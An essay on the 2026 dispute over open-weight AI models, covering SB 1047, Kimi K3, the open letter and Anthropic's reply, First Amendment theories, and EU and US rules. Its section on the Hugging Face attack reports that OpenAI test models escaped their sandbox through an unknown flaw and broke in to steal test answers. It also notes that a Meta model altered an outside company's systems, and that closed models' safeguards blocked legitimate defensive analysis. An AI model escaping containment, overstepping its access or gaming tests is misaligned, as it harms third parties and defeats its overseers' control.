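California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models trained with very large amounts of computing. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein in Lawfare, describes the version the state senate passed in May 2024. A developer would have had to either certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as the model helping somebody make a biological weapon capable of mass killing, or take precautions against such uses. Few precautions still work once other people have the weights, so in practice a developer who couldn't certify a model couldn't have published its weights.

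Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said the bill made the mistake of regulating a technology instead of its applications. His example was the electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor manufacturers liable for the bombs, everybody would lose the blenders too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made much the same argument.

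The comparison is fair to makers who can't tell what their customers will build. But a motor is a minor part of a guided bomb, and the bomber still has to find the explosive and know how to assemble it all. A capable model may supply much of that knowledge. The bill also asked for less than Ng's example suggests. As the Lawfare article points out, a developer had to show only that nobody could reasonably expect its model to help cause a disaster, not that the model was perfectly safe.

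Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a later version that September. He complained, much as Ng had, that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. But he also said that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that smaller models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, which is a reason to regulate more models.

### Kimi K3 and talk of a ban

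On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the idea of banning Chinese models was gaining support in the administration again. In 2025 officials had considered letting American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared the plan would stifle innovation had stopped it, but some of them had since left.

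The administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but continued to support open weights in general (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". China's government was apparently also considering export limits on Chinese AI (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026).

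Twenty-five companies and organisations published a letter on 24 July defending open weights, and by early August it had 235 signers (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). On 27 July, Anthropic published its reply and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on schedule. The files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which would take about three and a half hours to download over a gigabit connection.

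The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials had spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. They backed off for the time being after an outcry from Silicon Valley. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) pointed out on 5 August that the government could still use several of these measures.

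### What the letter's signers claim

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that publishing weights spreads wealth and power more widely, not that weights are neutral. This argument is closer to the cypherpunks' case for encryption than to the gun slogan.

The signers' economic argument is that a startup or university can build on an open model without training its own or paying top prices for every task. This is largely right, but it is strongest for ordinary models, and the dispute in Washington was mainly about the most capable ones. The signers themselves recommend saving the most capable systems for the hardest problems and using cheaper, specialised ones for everything else.

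They also argue that open weights increase competition and give customers control, since a company that runs its own copy can't be locked in by a supplier. In June, for example, Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight because of a government order, whereas customers with downloaded weights could have kept running their models.

The signers admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable capabilities. This is a good reason to give defenders capable models but a weaker one to publish the weights, because a closed provider could supply the same capabilities to defenders it had vetted.

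Next they argue that openness may make AI safer. They are right that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that outside researchers learn a great deal from models whose internals they can examine. Their comparison with open-source software is less convincing, because nobody can find flaws by reading weights, as programmers can by reading source code. Most software users will also install a correction, while people who prefer a flawed model can keep it.

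The signers come closest to the regulation claim when they ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". With scam emails, a government can reasonably wait for evidence of harm before acting. The letter doesn't mention biology, where waiting could be disastrous.

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for conquest or repression. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to this threat because the most dangerous model may be one a government trains in secret.

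He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may add to this risk because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But he says banning American companies from using them wouldn't help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is a version of the saying that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, though many supporters of open models regarded his company as their chief opponent.

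Instead of a ban, Amodei wants to keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He adds that the testing would have to be global to work.

Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails. The same test would probably affect open and closed developers differently. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters, check its customers and try again, but an open developer has to make the model itself safe, in a way that survives further training by strangers. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, a strict test could end the release of the best open models even without a ban. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s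 AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, accepts this consequence. He opposes a general ban but thinks that safety reviews are ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter but rejects the idea that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". The signers had made the narrower claim that defenders need capable models, which could be true even if attackers gained more. Amodei still offers a good counterexample. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defending against it would take years even if all went well. He presents this as a concern to test before release, and the evidence on how much models help beginners in a laboratory is still thin.

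The two sides therefore disagree more about timing than about bans. The signers want protections to follow evidence of harm, while Amodei wants developers to produce evidence of safety before release.

Each side also has money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that how a company makes money often predicts its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, as Shepard (2026) also notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Anthropic sells access to closed models, was preparing to go public, and would benefit from rules that slowed its Chinese rivals. But financial interests don't explain every position, since Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models and both signed the letter. OpenAI signed days after its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned that a world dominated by open weights could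 lead to "full AI communism", as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack that month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face also became part of the dispute. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network. Staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the material was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

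Five days later OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attackers were its own models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with reduced refusals, on a set of hacking problems. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that was supposed to limit their internet access, escaped those limits and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

Some accounts of the defence went further than Hugging Face's own. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company had used the Chinese model to detect the attack. Hugging Face says that AI helped detect it, but names GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, concluded from the episode that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Hugging Face, however, had written that the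 episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, argued for them more strongly when he spoke to Forlini, calling them the fastest way to give every defender what attackers already had.

The incident shows that the letter's signers were right that closed models can do serious damage even in their developer's hands. No one has shown that open weights played any part in the attack. But afterwards OpenAI could deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and restrict access to it, which it couldn't have done with published copies.

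The defence is a real example of an open model doing necessary work that closed ones refused. Much of the difficulty, though, came from providers that couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams wider access. Such access, arranged in advance, might have solved most of the problem, but it wouldn't have kept the stolen passwords and keys inside Hugging Face's own network, as running GLM-5.2 did. Rob T. Lee of SANS, a training organisation, who helped write a review of the incident, advises security teams to test an open model before they need one and not to treat a provider's exception process as a fallback.

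GLM-5.2 also helps attackers. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that the model's safeguards allow it to help build working cyberattacks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, worries that restricting American models while Chinese ones remain unrestricted may leave everybody less safe. Replying to a related argument, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*) calls equal access "the bad scenario", because if both sides get a new model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of harm before defenders finish repairing their software. He wants defenders to have the better model first. Open models currently trail closed ones by some months, which gives defenders roughly that advantage, provided the closed providers let them use the better models.

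### Waiting for the first serious harm

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the dispute to the gun debate. He paraphrases supporters of open models as saying that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", and he refers to their faith in a "good guy with an AI". He describes himself as neutral. He thinks open weights probably won't last, but he doesn't want AI safety campaigners to spend their influence on banning them.

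His reasoning is that people hate paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. If criminals use an open model to do billions of dollars of damage, he thinks governments will restrict such models long before the internet collapses. He expects bioterrorism to follow a similar course. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first successful attack would probably be small but still cause a panic.

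The history of guns only partly supports this theory. Britain banned most handguns after a man murdered 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane in 1996. In the United States, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook school in December 2012, and four months later the Senate rejected wider background checks. Open models have well-organised supporters too, including some of the world's richest companies.

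A restriction imposed after the harm would also leave the model that caused it on people's disks. Alexander accepts this drawback for hacking, where defenders can repair their systems. For biology, he concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to warn people before a large one.

### Are weights speech?

In the United States, critics would challenge any restriction on publishing weights under the First Amendment, citing the encryption cases of the 1990s, in which judges treated source code as speech.

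Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that language models deserve protection because their training text is speech and choosing that text takes judgment, just as editing an anthology does. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. If Paradis is right, a law aimed at weights would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test that few laws pass. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the choice of safeguards is also an editorial decision, and that Americans have a right to receive what the models produce.

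In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) answers that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights are lists of billions of numbers that even experts cannot read. People use weights mainly to make a computer do something. In the Lawfare article, he, Salib and Bloomfield add that developers design AI systems to produce statements that nobody at the company believes or has even thought of. On this view, courts should apply at most a milder test, under which a law is valid if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

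Paradis has a good reply to the point about readability, which is that nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either. But people also use models to write and run programs, whereas they only look at photographs. His argument is also weaker for the abilities that worry governments most. A model's skill at programming, for instance, comes partly from exercises marked by a computer and has little to do with anyone's point of view. A law against publishing models that can build biological weapons would target what the models can do, so the milder test seems more suitable.

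*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes a position between the two, concluding that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Bernstein judges' complaints suggest that these might include clear standards, firm deadlines and a quick appeal to a court.

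Opponents of regulation used to make the neutral tool argument, but in this dispute its supporters do. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defend regulation by calling AI systems "tools". Paradis opposes regulating weights directly because he thinks they carry a point of view.

### The rules so far

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to write some of the technical documents that other developers must provide to regulators and customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of systemic-risk models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report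 serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

From August 2026 the Act also let the European Commission fine developers and ask them to withdraw or recall a model. Only the developer of a closed model could fully comply with a recall.

California followed SB 1047 with a milder law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers of models trained with the most computing power to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers that comply can still release their models' weights. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

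American export law has mostly not restricted published weights. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded public ones (*The open weight paradox*), and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to two closed models, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

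The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to the availability of comparable models elsewhere, which is the substitution claim applied to countries. An article in Just Security similarly predicts that if America stopped releasing open models, the rest of the world would build on Chinese ones. Nobody could have carried out a similar order about Kimi K3 after 27 July.

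Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if officials apply them at the right points. According to another article in Just Security, checking every foreign user would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. The US government also has a voluntary programme for reviewing new models, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently leaves out open-weight ones. He objects to this omission. He says Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, altered an outside company's systems during a test, and he argues that Meta's plan to publish the next version's weights is no reason to examine that version less carefully.

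### Who can enforce a rule about use?

Suppose Congress accepted the regulation claim in full and punished only harmful uses of AI. The law would work quite well against a bank that used an open model to deny loans unfairly, because the bank has an address, keeps records and has customers who complain.

It would work much less well against an extortionist who had downloaded Kimi K3 and ran it on his own machines. Moonshot would receive no requests from him, so it would have nothing to refuse or report. The police would usually hear of the crime from a victim, after the damage was done, and would then have to trace him, perhaps in a country that doesn't help American detectives. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse, but here no firm would be providing access.

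MacCarthy replies that attackers would still need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company to run them, and American law can reach both. He compares the claim that a ban would be useless with the slogan about outlaws and guns, and points out that gun laws have improved public safety in many countries. He is too confident about downloads, because people can pass weights directly to each other, as they did with the Liberator's files. His point about computing is stronger. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory takes about twenty specialised processors with 80 gigabytes each, so many criminals would have to rent them. Cloud companies can ask customers who they are and cut off any whose rented machines are attacking other networks.

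Smaller models are easier to run in private. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure said that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop computers, without costing a fortune. If that is right, a gang could run it in a spare room without a cloud company knowing.

In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, the software developer Dries Buytaert offers a better principle than regulating use alone. Governments set safety standards for car makers, test drivers and punish drunk driving, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a drunk customer. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. Buytaert would treat AI the same way and only rarely block a model's release. For an open model, the developer controls the training and the decision to publish, the hosting site controls what it lists, and the user controls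 the rest. A law about use alone would leave out the developer, the only one of the three who can act before copies exist.
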